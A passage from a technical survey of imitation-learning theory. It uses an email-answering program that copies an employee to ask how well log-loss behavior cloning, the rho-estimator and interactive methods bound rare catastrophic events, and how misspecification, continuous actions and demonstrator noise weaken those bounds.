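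Cohen and colleagues give a reason in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to think that this problem arises outside contrived cases. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a bad event, but they generally work to keep the chance of a devastating one far below 1%. So if a demonstrator almost never causes some event, that is a hint that the event may be very bad. A rise from 1% to 2% should then worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Total variation is 0.01 in both cases. Reverse KL is larger for the second rise, at 0.15 nats compared with 0.0039, but a factor of 39 seems small for the difference in stakes. The probability ratio is 2 in the first case and ten million in the second.

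### What n clean records can show

All of these limits start from p, and so far p has been a number that someone simply knew. Suppose instead that the company has n recorded runs and none contains a leak. If the employee leaks with probability p per run, independently, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a batch of a model's outputs misses a rare event. Setting it to 5% and solving gives

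$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, a clean record shows only that the employee's rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, even though it can make the effect look more frequent than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. In the company's record, a run with an unnoticed leak would count as clean.

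With 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion clean runs, or about 8,200 years at 1,000 runs a day. The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

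A better learning algorithm doesn't remove this limit. Two employees might behave identically except that one never leaks and the other leaks once in n runs on average. With probability 37%, n runs by the second employee contain no leak, and no algorithm can determine from such a record which employee produced it. Refusing every action that is missing from the records would be safe but impractical, because almost every email is new. The algorithm therefore has to generalize to histories that the records don't contain, and it needs some other basis for deciding what the employee would never do there.

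One could object that nobody starts from total ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety argues that developers take precautions before a car ever drives, and that safe miles add to whatever confidence those precautions justify, though the contributor notes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Suppose the company is 90% sure beforehand that the employee never leaks, and otherwise thinks the rate is one in a thousand. After 3,000 clean runs, it should assign the higher rate a probability of only 0.55%. Its estimate of the chance of a leak in the next run is then 5.5 in a million, far below the one in a thousand that the rule of three gives. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the initial 90% confidence, which the records did not supply.

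### Structure that would escape the limit

The simplest solution is a hard constraint. If the mail server rejects every outside address, the program cannot forward a thread to one, regardless of what it learned or how few records it had. The evidence for safety comes from the server's design. But someone has to specify the event in advance, and a server rule will not catch a secret leaked over ten individually harmless replies to a legitimate customer.

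The company can also restrict the program to actions known to be safe. For example, its lawyers might approve fifty replies, and the program could only send one of them or save a draft for a manager. If no sequence of these actions can cause the disaster, q is zero, and the records affect only how useful the program is. It is hard to find a set of actions that is safe in every combination and varied enough for the job.

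A bound on the probability ratio covers every event, including those nobody specified. With such a bound, evidence from outside the training records that p is small also limits the program's probability, though the bound itself does not measure p. If decades of experience across an industry show that employees leak less than once in 100 million runs, a ratio of at most 10 limits the program to less than once in 10 million. However, the ratios multiply across steps, so keeping the total within 1.01 over a run of 100 steps requires a ratio of about 1.0001 per step.

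It is also hard to see how a company could establish such a bound from a person's records alone. The bound requires the employee to be nearly as likely as the program to take any action the program could take, and the company cannot verify this for rare actions from the records. Theorems that give a small reverse KL tend to assume something similar. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) shows that reverse KL is at most a constant times b·H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, if no candidate policy makes any trajectory more than e^b times as likely as the demonstrator does. For rare events, this assumption limits q more tightly than the conclusion does. With b = 7, the assumption alone limits q to about 1,100 times p, or 1.1 in a million. If H² is 0.01, the theorem gives a reverse KL of around 0.07 nats, ignoring the constant, which would allow q to reach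 about half a percent.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds reverse KL for behavior cloning. It treats the learned policy as a mixture of the recorded frequencies and a fixed distribution, whose weight shrinks as records accumulate. The bound is infinite if the fixed distribution gives any probability to an action that the demonstrator never takes.

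Rare actions are easier to learn about if the demonstrator is itself a model whose probabilities the learner can read. The learner can then find out from a single visit to a history that an action has probability one in a billion, without waiting for the demonstrator to take it. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, a learner that sees the demonstrator's full distribution over actions at each visited state can reach a small reverse KL under a weaker assumption than the ratio bound. It still learns nothing directly about states that no run has visited.

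Even an established ratio bound is relative to what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. Vyas and colleagues consider a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and an instruction to print it. The safe model would also print the text, so the bound allows the copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can meet this standard and still enable verbatim copying. For the email program, the equivalent is a fraudster's message that is convincing enough to fool the employee. In that thread p might be one half, so bounding the risk by a multiple of p would not be reassuring.

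## What log-loss behavior cloning provably achieves

For more than a decade, the standard theory of behavior cloning gave weak guarantees for long runs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a worst-case bound of εH² on the performance gap between imitator and demonstrator over H steps, where ε is the imitator's error rate per step on the demonstrator's histories. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger as the remedy. Because DAgger also trains on histories that the imitator has produced, the gap is at most uHε, where ε is now the error rate on the imitator's own histories and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the gap if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

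Foster and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning does much better than this if it minimizes the log loss and the learner can represent the demonstrator. Let d be the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's trajectory distributions. With n recorded runs and a finite set Π of candidate policies,

$$d\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of candidates, and δ is the chance that the records happen to be misleading. The horizon does not appear.

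### Why a whole run counts as one observation

Log-loss behavior cloning picks the candidate policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. It goes wrong only if some candidate π far from the demonstrator's policy π*, as measured by a distance d(π), makes those runs at least as probable as π* does. The proof bounds the probability that this happens.

Start with a single run τ by the demonstrator, and take the square root of the ratio between the probabilities that π and π* give it. By the definition of squared Hellinger distance, the average of this square root is

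$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sqrt{\frac{P^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}}=\sum_\tau\sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)\,P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}=1-\tfrac12 d(\pi).$$

The runs are independent, so the product of these square roots over n runs has average (1 − d(π)/2)^n, which is at most e^(−n·d(π)/2). The learner can choose π over π* only if the product is at least 1. By *Markov's inequality*, a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 with probability at most its average, so the learner chooses π over π* with probability at most e^(−n·d(π)/2). Summing over all candidates with d(π) > t bounds the probability of choosing any of them by |Π|·e^(−nt/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the theorem.

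For example, a candidate at distance 0.01 has a lower log loss than the employee's own policy on 2,000 recorded runs with probability at most e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. That bound would be enough if the company had only a few candidates. With a huge number of them, one may have a lower log loss by luck unless there are many more recorded runs.

The proof uses realizability, the assumption that π* is in the policy class, to guarantee that π's log loss on the training data is no higher than π*'s. It also requires independent runs, so it does not cover learning from a single long trajectory. It makes no use of what happens within a run, so each run counts as one observation, regardless of its length.

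### From distance to lost reward

Suppose first that the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action after the same history. For a run τ by the demonstrator, let s(τ) be the probability that the imitator would have taken the same action at every step. Then

$$d=2\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\big[1-\sqrt{s(\tau)}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\big[1-s(\tau)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. Only runs where this happens can lose reward, and each can lose at most R, the largest possible total reward, so the average reward lost is at most R·d. Foster and colleagues give the bound as 4R·d, using a somewhat longer argument.

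Their proof makes it clearer why errors do not compound. They prove that the chance of a departure is the same whether the demonstrator acts and we ask at each step what the imitator would have done, or the imitator acts and we ask what the demonstrator would have done. Until the first departure, both policies see the same histories, so the proof does not have to analyze the imitator's own histories separately.

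The log-loss theorem directly bounds the share of runs that contain a mistake. The older analysis started from the mismatch rate per step, so it had to allow for the mismatches being spread over as many runs as possible. Suppose one customer in 1,000 writes in Dutch, the records contain no such customer, and the program gets every step of a Dutch thread wrong. The mismatch rate and the share of runs with a mistake are then both 0.001. If each run has 100 steps, the mismatch rate alone guarantees only that at most a tenth of runs contain a mistake.

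A demonstrator who acts at random is harder to match. The program from earlier that grants refunds 60% of the time where the employee grants them 50% of the time has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.010, but its total variation is 0.1. If a refund is worth R more than a voucher, that program's average reward is off by a tenth of R, ten times what R·d would allow. The bound for the general case is

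$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 d}\;+\;O\big(R\log(R/\varepsilon)\big)\,d\;+\;\varepsilon$$

for any small ε. The quantity σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices change the expected total reward, and it is at most R². If the employee varies only the wording of replies that are equally good, σ² is zero and the square-root term disappears. Otherwise, halving the loss takes about four times as many runs, where a deterministic demonstrator would need only twice as many. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. In the worst case, every algorithm has at least a one in eight chance of losing an amount proportional to √(σ²/n).

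For very rare catastrophes, however, the bound on their probability is close to d whether or not the demonstrator is random. The square root weakens the bound for choices the employee makes often, such as refunds, because a large change in how often the learner makes a common choice adds little to the Hellinger distance.

### How many demonstrations the bound asks for

Suppose that log|Π| is one million, so specifying one policy in Π takes about 1.44 million bits, or 180 kilobytes. Solving the bound for n gives 2·(1,000,000 + log(1/δ))/d runs. The choice of δ barely matters here, because allowing only a one-in-a-billion chance of misleading records adds about 21 to the million.

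| Target for d | Runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a day | Highest leak rate if the employee leaks once in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 million | 550 years | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 20 billion | 55,000 years | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2 trillion | 5.5 million years | about 1 in a million |

The middle row is also roughly what a company needs to bring total variation below 0.01 when the employee's behavior is stochastic, though the first row would be enough for a deterministic employee.

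These are upper bounds, and a learner on a real task may need far fewer runs, because the proof allows every candidate to be as misleading as mathematically possible. With only two candidates and δ = 0.01, the bound for a distance of 0.000001 would still be about 11 million runs, the same order as the 3 million clean runs that the rule of three requires for a leak rate of one in a million. So a better theory of how networks generalize might remove most of the factor of a million that comes from log|Π|, but it could not remove the 1/d factor without information from outside the records.

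### Where the horizon can come back

The bound has no explicit horizon term, but log|Π| can depend on the horizon H. It stays fixed as runs get longer if the same parameters govern every step, as in a transformer language model, which applies the same weights at each token. If the learner instead fits a separate policy for each of the H steps, the logarithms add up and log|Π| is H times as large. For example, if the policy is a table that assigns an action to each state, log|Π| is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions, and a separate table for every step multiplies this by H. The bound then grows quadratically in H, as in the older theory, with one factor of H from the separate tables and the other from the reward.

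Real networks have continuous weights, so their Π is infinite. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in Π, where the allowed error must shrink in proportion to 1/H. This reintroduces only a logarithmic dependence on the horizon for simple parametric families. The dependence can be polynomial for richer families, and Foster and colleagues leave open what the best possible dependence is.

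The reward bound also assumes that R is fixed, which suits a task scored once at the end, such as by whether the customer's problem was solved. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon H, and the loss grows in proportion to H even for a deterministic demonstrator. With a random demonstrator, the number of runs needed to keep the loss constant can grow with the square of H. It grows only linearly if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a constant.

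The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. Both of its trajectory distributions involve the same customers and software, and each situation counts in proportion to how often it appears in the records. Suppose one thread in 10,000 is attempted fraud and the program mishandles every such thread. If the employee is deterministic, this adds between 0.0001 and 0.0002 to d. If fraudsters then learn of the program and send one thread in ten, the program goes wrong in a tenth of its runs, but the bound does not change.

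The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting candidate. If the imitator's log loss per run is ε above the minimum, the bound on d rises by at most 2ε, again without a factor for the horizon. Minimizing mismatches is less tolerant of imperfect training. Foster and colleagues show that it achieves a similar guarantee when the demonstrator and all the candidates are deterministic and the fit to the records is perfect, but if the fit is off by a small rate ε per step, the possible loss rises to R·H·ε. Even with log loss, catastrophes require very accurate training, since a target of 0.000001 would require training to end within about half a millionth of a nat per run of the best possible fit. For comparison, *Learning When to Stop* gives a likelihood argument that the demonstrator's own policy can fall short of the best fit by (log|Π| + log(2/δ))/n, which is 0.005 nats per run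 with 200 million runs.

### Testing horizon independence

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator was a network of the same design that started from fresh random weights. The shared design was meant to ensure that the imitator could represent the demonstrator. They varied the horizon and the number of recorded runs, and rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average total reward was at most 1.

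In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the network receives the screen image as input and selects one of nine actions. As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall in reward stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer runs helped because they contain more examples.

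The text-generation task asked a small version of the GPT-2 language model to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. Here the shortfall did grow with the horizon. The proposed explanation is that longer sequences need a more complex policy, so log|Π| has to grow too. A proxy for complexity, computed from the sizes of the demonstrator network's weights, rose with sequence length. It rose much less in a driving game on a grid, where the shortfall also grew only mildly. These results fit the theory but test it weakly, because the same explanation could account for a shortfall that grew or one that didn't, and a strong test is most desirable for language.

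The experiments also don't show that the log loss was responsible for the results, since training on squared error did about as well on Walker2d and the driving game. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs would also barely change the average reward.

On Walker2d, the demonstrator always applied one exact set of joint forces, while the imitator drew its forces from a bell curve. The squared Hellinger distance between two such policies is 2, the maximum, however narrow the curve. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore gives no bound on this task and does not explain the good result there. Foster and colleagues report that an estimated Hellinger distance tracked reward well during training on Walker2d, but that estimate presumably compares two bell curves.

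### What asking the demonstrator can add

Foster and colleagues prove that if the learner can represent the demonstrator, no method that questions the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, improves on log-loss cloning across all sets of policies. Their example for deterministic demonstrators has two states, two actions and two candidate policies that differ only after a rare opening. In the email version, an unusual complaint arrives in about one run in 56n, and two possible employees would answer it differently. After n runs, the learner has probably never seen the complaint. Asking questions doesn't help, because the complaint is just as rare while the learner is practicing. Any algorithm therefore loses at least H/(448n) on average for one of the two employees.

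Interaction can still help with particular sets of policies. If each step has its own parameters, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with the most reward the learner can lose through a single mistake from which the demonstrator could recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without an assumption of this kind about recovery, even a learner that actively queries the demonstrator cannot avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* shows that interaction matters much more when the recorded demonstrator is a noisy version of the one the learner should match.

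In two other examples from Foster and colleagues, interaction gives the learner an arbitrarily large advantage, but neither offers much reassurance about safety. In the first, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, and the second action can repair any mistake in the first. An interactive learner quickly earns full reward by learning the repair instead of the pattern, so its runs need not resemble the demonstrator's. In the second, the learner identifies the demonstrator's policy by steering into a state the demonstrator never visits. A company would be unlikely to want its program to explore this way with real customers.

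### Continuous actions

The proof assumes that the imitator can choose exactly the same action as the demonstrator, which is reasonable for words and mouse clicks but not for steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider a learner that sees n noiseless samples of an unknown function with bounded slope. The learner can reach an average error of about 1/n, but in the worst case it almost never outputs the exact value. Its mismatch rate is then 1 however large n is, so a guarantee based on mismatches or Hellinger distance gives no useful bound.

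One could hope that small errors in steering have small effects. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they need not, even in systems chosen to be forgiving. The demonstrator in their theorem is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially fast both with the demonstrator in control and with no control at all. There are nevertheless problems where a learner can bring its error on the demonstrator's data down to about ε, while any smooth, simple imitator incurs an error in use of at least

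$$C\cdot\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon,\;c\}$$

for some constants C and c. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. By contrast, the older theory for discrete actions had growth of at most the square of the horizon.

The construction uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the records which system is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would be a poor imitation. Small errors grow exponentially in one of the two systems, whichever imitator the learner chooses. The result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the records, including one that is given the reward.

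The result does not hold for every imitator, since policies that commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*), or whose randomness varies with the state, can avoid this particular construction. In simulations of the hard system, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Even so, zero input and random input both did better in the long run than every learned policy, because the system settles down by itself. Demonstrations that cover enough variation around the usual path also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on both action chunking and such demonstrations. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable,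 no type of policy can avoid exponential error growth when learning from recorded demonstrations alone.

Rounding the actions to a finite set lets the log-loss theorem apply again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyzes the error this introduces. The learner can match the rounded actions, but it then executes them where the demonstrator would have taken the original ones, and more data does not remove that difference. The effect of the difference grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the rounded policy changes gradually from state to state. Dividing each action into equal bins tends to preserve this smoothness. A rounding scheme learned from data can violate it even when its average error on the demonstrator's runs is small, and the loss of reward can then be large.

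## When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

The main guarantee for log-loss behavior cloning assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, which is almost certainly false when the demonstrator is human. If every policy the learner can represent differs at least a little from the demonstrator's, minimizing the log loss can select one that is hundreds of times further from the demonstrator's than the closest one is, and the gap can widen as runs get longer.

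### Why a person is hard to represent

The program has no access to some of what the employee knows. Suppose the employee sees warnings about one customer in ten on a screen that the recording software doesn't capture, and grants refunds to everyone else. Without the warnings, a program fits the records best by granting 90% of requests at random, including 90% of those the employee would refuse. The records also give misleading evidence about what follows a refund, because the employee never gave refunds to customers with warnings, but a tenth of the program's refunds will go to them. This breaks the earlier fairness condition, since the same visible action has different consequences depending on who takes it.

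*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples from robotics. A human driver at an intersection can read hand gestures that a car's software may not recognize, and a humanoid robot's body can't reproduce every human movement. Recording a person who steers the robot remotely doesn't fully solve this, because parts wear out and no two robots are built exactly alike.

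The employee may also remember a customer from last year, while the program has only the current thread. If the employee stopped offering vouchers in June, a program trained on the whole year will still offer some. The recorded runs are then no longer independent draws from one distribution, which the theorem also requires. A larger model can represent more complicated habits, but it increases log|Π|, and therefore the number of runs needed, and it cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

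### How the log loss picks the worse candidate

Suppose the employee is deterministic, each run has 1,000 steps, and one customer in 100,000 writes in Welsh. The learner can choose between only two programs. Program A matches the employee exactly except in Welsh threads, where it gives each of the employee's actions a probability of one half. Program B matches the employee in Welsh threads, but in the 2% of threads that ask for a refund, it gets the first step wrong one time in five.

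Program A mishandles one thread in 100,000 and program B one in 250, so a company would presumably want A. Maximum likelihood selects B, however, because A has the higher log loss. A million recorded runs contain about ten Welsh threads, each of which adds 1,000 × log 2, or 693, to A's log loss, for a total of about 6,930. They also contain about 20,000 refund requests, each of which adds log(1/0.8), or 0.223, to B's log loss, or about 4,460 in total.

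More data only makes this choice more certain. Longer runs make it worse, because A's loss on a Welsh thread grows with every step, while each of B's faults is a single wrong step. With runs of 10,000 steps, B would still be chosen if its fault affected 20% of all threads. The log loss is also the same whether B's wrong first step is a mistaken refusal or a leak.

If A gave zero probability to even one Welsh word the employee wrote, a single thread in the records containing that word would make A's loss infinite. Any candidate with a finite loss would rank above A, even one that mishandles nearly every other thread. If every candidate gives zero probability to something in the records, all the losses are infinite and the method cannot rank the candidates.

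### The approximation ratio

According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), the theory of learning without realizability is more or less complete for single yes-or-no predictions. If the set of candidate predictors is not too rich, choosing the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data gives an error rate close to the best candidate's, whatever process produced the data. Sequences are harder because one error can lead to others.

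Rohatgi and colleagues measure how much harder. Let d(π) again be the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of π and the demonstrator. They look for guarantees of the form

$$d(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}d(\pi)\;+\;\varepsilon_n,$$

where ε_n shrinks to zero as the number of runs n grows. The constant C is the *approximation ratio*. With C = 1, unlimited data would give a policy as close to the demonstrator as the best candidate. In the Welsh example, d is 0.00002 for A and 0.0042 for B, so the log loss has a ratio of about 211.

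The example adapts a construction that Rohatgi and colleagues use to show that the ratio for log loss can be as large as a constant times H·log W, where W is the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for any action exceeds a candidate's. Without a limit on W, the ratio has no limit, even if no probability is exactly zero. With 1,000 steps and one Welsh thread in 100,000, a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ at each Welsh step would be enough for their construction.

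A developer can easily limit W by requiring every candidate to give every action a probability of at least one in a billion, which keeps log W to at most 20.7. But each candidate will then occasionally do things the employee never does.

With such a limit, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log-loss behavior cloning achieves a ratio of order H·(log W)/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of misleading records. The division by δ reflects the danger that a rare record will mislead the learner. In 1,000 recorded runs there is a 1% chance of seeing a Welsh thread, but a single one adds 693 to program A's loss, while all of B's mistakes together add about 4.5 to B's.

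A form of cross-validation removes the δ from the ratio, which is then of order H·log W. The developer splits the records into 2·log(2/δ) parts, trains a separate policy on each part in the first half, and uses the remaining parts to choose among these policies.

### Scoring whole runs with a bounded loss

A different estimator removes the horizon from the ratio entirely. The *ρ-estimator*, which the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed with Sart, compares every candidate with every other. In the version for imitation, the learner chooses

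$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\!\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)}{\pi'(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)}\right),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}.$$

Replacing g(x) with −log x would give maximum likelihood again. But g lies between −1 and 1, so no single run can contribute more than 1, however improbable it is under a candidate.

In the Welsh example, each of the ten Welsh threads now counts against A by almost exactly 1, and each of the 20,000 refund requests counts in A's favor by 0.056. The total is about 1,105 in A's favor, so the ρ-estimator selects A.

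Rohatgi and colleagues prove a constant ratio for this estimator, with a constant of 68. Its sampling error shrinks at the same rate as in the realizable theorem, although the constants in the proof require about 140 times as many runs. The learner needs no knowledge of the environment and no further contact with the demonstrator.

Suppose H is 1,000, the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of one in a million, and every candidate satisfies the one-in-a-billion floor. The table shows what the bounds allow with unlimited data for an employee who leaks once in a billion runs. The log loss figures leave out unknown constants.

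| Method | Approximation ratio | Largest squared Hellinger distance | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best candidate | 1 | 0.000001 | about 1 in a million |
| ρ-estimator | 68 | 0.000068 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| Log loss with cross-validation | about 20,700 | 0.021 | about 1 in 48 |
| Log loss alone, 99% confidence | about 2 million | no useful bound | no useful bound |

These are worst cases, and a network trained on real email may do far better. Foster and colleagues showed that the log loss also avoids the problem if some candidate is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence. But this divergence, of the demonstrator from the candidate, is huge whenever the candidate gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does, and for program A it is about 10²⁹⁶.

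The ρ-estimator is hard to compute, and nobody trains large networks with it. It has to search over pairs of policies at once, and its score multiplies ratios over the whole run, so the score does not split into separate terms for each step as the log loss does.

### Why a better step-by-step loss does not solve the problem

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that replacing the log loss with another function applied at each step cannot in general bring the ratio below order H. Their theorem covers sets of policies in which each step has its own parameters, so that minimizing a sum over steps means fitting each step separately. It holds even for a learner that knows the demonstrator's policy exactly up to the current step, and so has no sampling error.

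The theorem is limited because its construction puts the best candidate at a distance of only 2^(−H) from the demonstrator. For 1,000 steps, that is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a thousand times that is still negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the barrier holds at distances large enough to matter. For the log loss itself, however, the Welsh example shows the problem at a realistic distance.

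A completely different algorithm might still be both fast and accurate. To test this, Rohatgi and colleagues study *autoregressive linear models*. These models compute fixed features of the text so far and choose the next token with probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Only the weights are learned. Such a model resembles the last layer of a language model, and training it with log-loss is efficient.

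They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio as low as e^((log H)^(1−c)), for any constant c > 0, if the model has at least as many features as steps. This expression grows more slowly than any power of H. The proof assumes that *learning parity with noise* is hard, an assumption cryptographers also rely on. The problem is to find a secret subset of bit positions from many bit strings, each with a label that is usually the parity of the bits in those positions.

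The result does not rule out a ratio such as √H, which would be about 32 for 1,000 steps. When there are only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that handles K steps at a time and achieves a ratio of order H/K. Its running time grows very quickly with K. For 1,000 steps, K = 10 reduces the ratio to around 100, but the running time is roughly e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

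The hardness result does not apply if the learner can read the demonstrator's probabilities, which is possible when the demonstrator is a model. Mixing those probabilities into the log loss at each step removes the dependence on W, though the ratio still grows with H.

### Learning which mistakes are costly

If some mistakes are unavoidable, a learner benefits from knowing which ones do harm. A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds can work out the consequences of each candidate policy in advance. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use this in a method based on a *Scheffé tournament*. Such a tournament typically compares two candidates by finding the situations and actions that one produces more often than the other, then checking which candidate produces them at a frequency closer to the demonstrator's.

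If rewards are at most 1 per step and the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, the winner's loss of reward is at most 3,000 times the smallest distance (twice the total variation) between a candidate's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, plus a sampling error. A smallest distance of 0.001 therefore allows a loss of 3 out of a possible 1,000, before sampling error. But a million candidates would require half a trillion pairwise comparisons, and nobody knows exactly how customers respond.

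When the environment is unknown, the learner has to learn by trial and error, which can take impossibly long. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues for problems with two actions, H steps and up to 2^H candidate policies, none of them the demonstrator's. To find a nearly optimal policy, an algorithm must make a number of queries proportional to the number of candidates. It can query a simulator or an oracle that returns the reward the demonstrator would go on to earn after any action. A human demonstrator could hardly give such precise answers, and even with them the number of queries can be around 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 steps.

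Espinosa-Dice and colleagues avoid this lower bound by assuming that in the demonstrator's situations, some available policy can always make nearly the best possible one-step improvement, whatever the reward. Their algorithm practices from situations in the records, and its loss due to misspecification grows only linearly with the horizon. This guarantee bounds lost reward but not the probability of a rare event. The algorithm must also make mistakes during practice to learn their consequences, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real customer's contract.

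### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

So far the goal has been to act as the employee does. But the company may want the program to act as the employee *means* to, without the typos and the occasional wrong attachment. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models this with

$$\pi_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu.$$

At each step, the employee follows the wanted policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from an error distribution ν. The wanted policy is among the candidates but did not produce the records, so log-loss cloning would copy the errors too.

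Suppose first that the learner knows both η and ν. It can fit the noisy version of each candidate policy to the records and keep the clean version of the best one. For a deterministic π*, the bound on the distance from the wanted policy is (1 + η)·(1 − η)^(−H−2) times the usual one. Over 1,000 steps this factor is 2.7 for 0.1% noise, about 24,000 for 1% and about 630 million for 2%. The corresponding lower bound has an extra factor of η, so at 1% noise the true worst-case factor lies between 230 and 24,000, ignoring constants.

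Few records show the wanted behavior from start to finish. At 1% noise, about one run in 23,000 contains no errors. If an early error puts the rest of a run in unusual situations, that run contains little information about what the employee would have done later in a normal run.

A learner can avoid this by taking its own actions and asking at each step what the demonstrator would do. An error in one answer then doesn't affect the next question. The corresponding factor is (1 + η)/(1 − η)², or 1.03 at 1% noise for any horizon. This factor applies to the distance measured on the learner's own states, and the learner still has to make that distance small.

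Ignoring constants, with log|Π| at one million and a target distance of 0.01, the offline bound for a deterministic employee requires about 2.4 trillion runs. An interactive algorithm in the same paper needs about 100 million and doesn't have to know η or ν. It assumes that errors are rare and spread out enough that the intended action is always the most common one. An employee who habitually makes the same mistake violates this assumption, and nothing in the records would distinguish the mistake from an intended action.

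The advantage of querying the demonstrator is less clear when the demonstrator's intended behavior is itself random. At 1% noise, the general bounds are about 23 quadrillion runs for offline learning and 10 quadrillion for interactive learning. At 2% noise, the offline bound is about 30,000 times larger than the interactive one.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* tested these ideas on a small transformer that adds 31 digits modulo 7, writing down the running total after each. In the noisy condition, the demonstrator replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after the first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 0.3% of the recorded runs had no errors. Behavior cloning learned nothing from the noisy runs, although it learned faster than the other methods when the demonstrator made no errors.

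Standard on-policy distillation also failed on the noisy task, even though it queries the demonstrator on the student's own states. The paper's variant, in which the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling one, reached perfect accuracy. Sampling adds the student's random errors to the text, and this demonstrator's answers are useless after such an error. The noise was designed to be this destructive, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism more than it shows how often it affects real records. In some milder settings, a little noise helped behavior cloning.

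A second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The demonstrator was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version that began at 9% accuracy. At a normal sampling temperature, the demonstrator solved 60% of the problems. All the interactive methods clearly beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40%. At temperature 4, which makes improbable tokens much more likely, the demonstrator solved none, and only the variants with the most-probable-token rule improved on the student's starting accuracy.

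### Bayesian imitators and sets of distributions

A Bayesian imitator averages over its candidates instead of picking one, and some of its guarantee survives without realizability. Let k be the forward KL of some candidate from the demonstrator over one run, and w the prior weight of that candidate. Then the imitator's total forward KL over n runs is at most

$$n\,k+\log\frac1w.$$

If the candidate is the true demonstrator, k is zero and the total stays finite however long the imitator works, so its errors must eventually become rare. Otherwise the bound grows without limit. With program B's k of 0.0045 nats and 1,000 runs a day, it grows by 4.5 nats a day.

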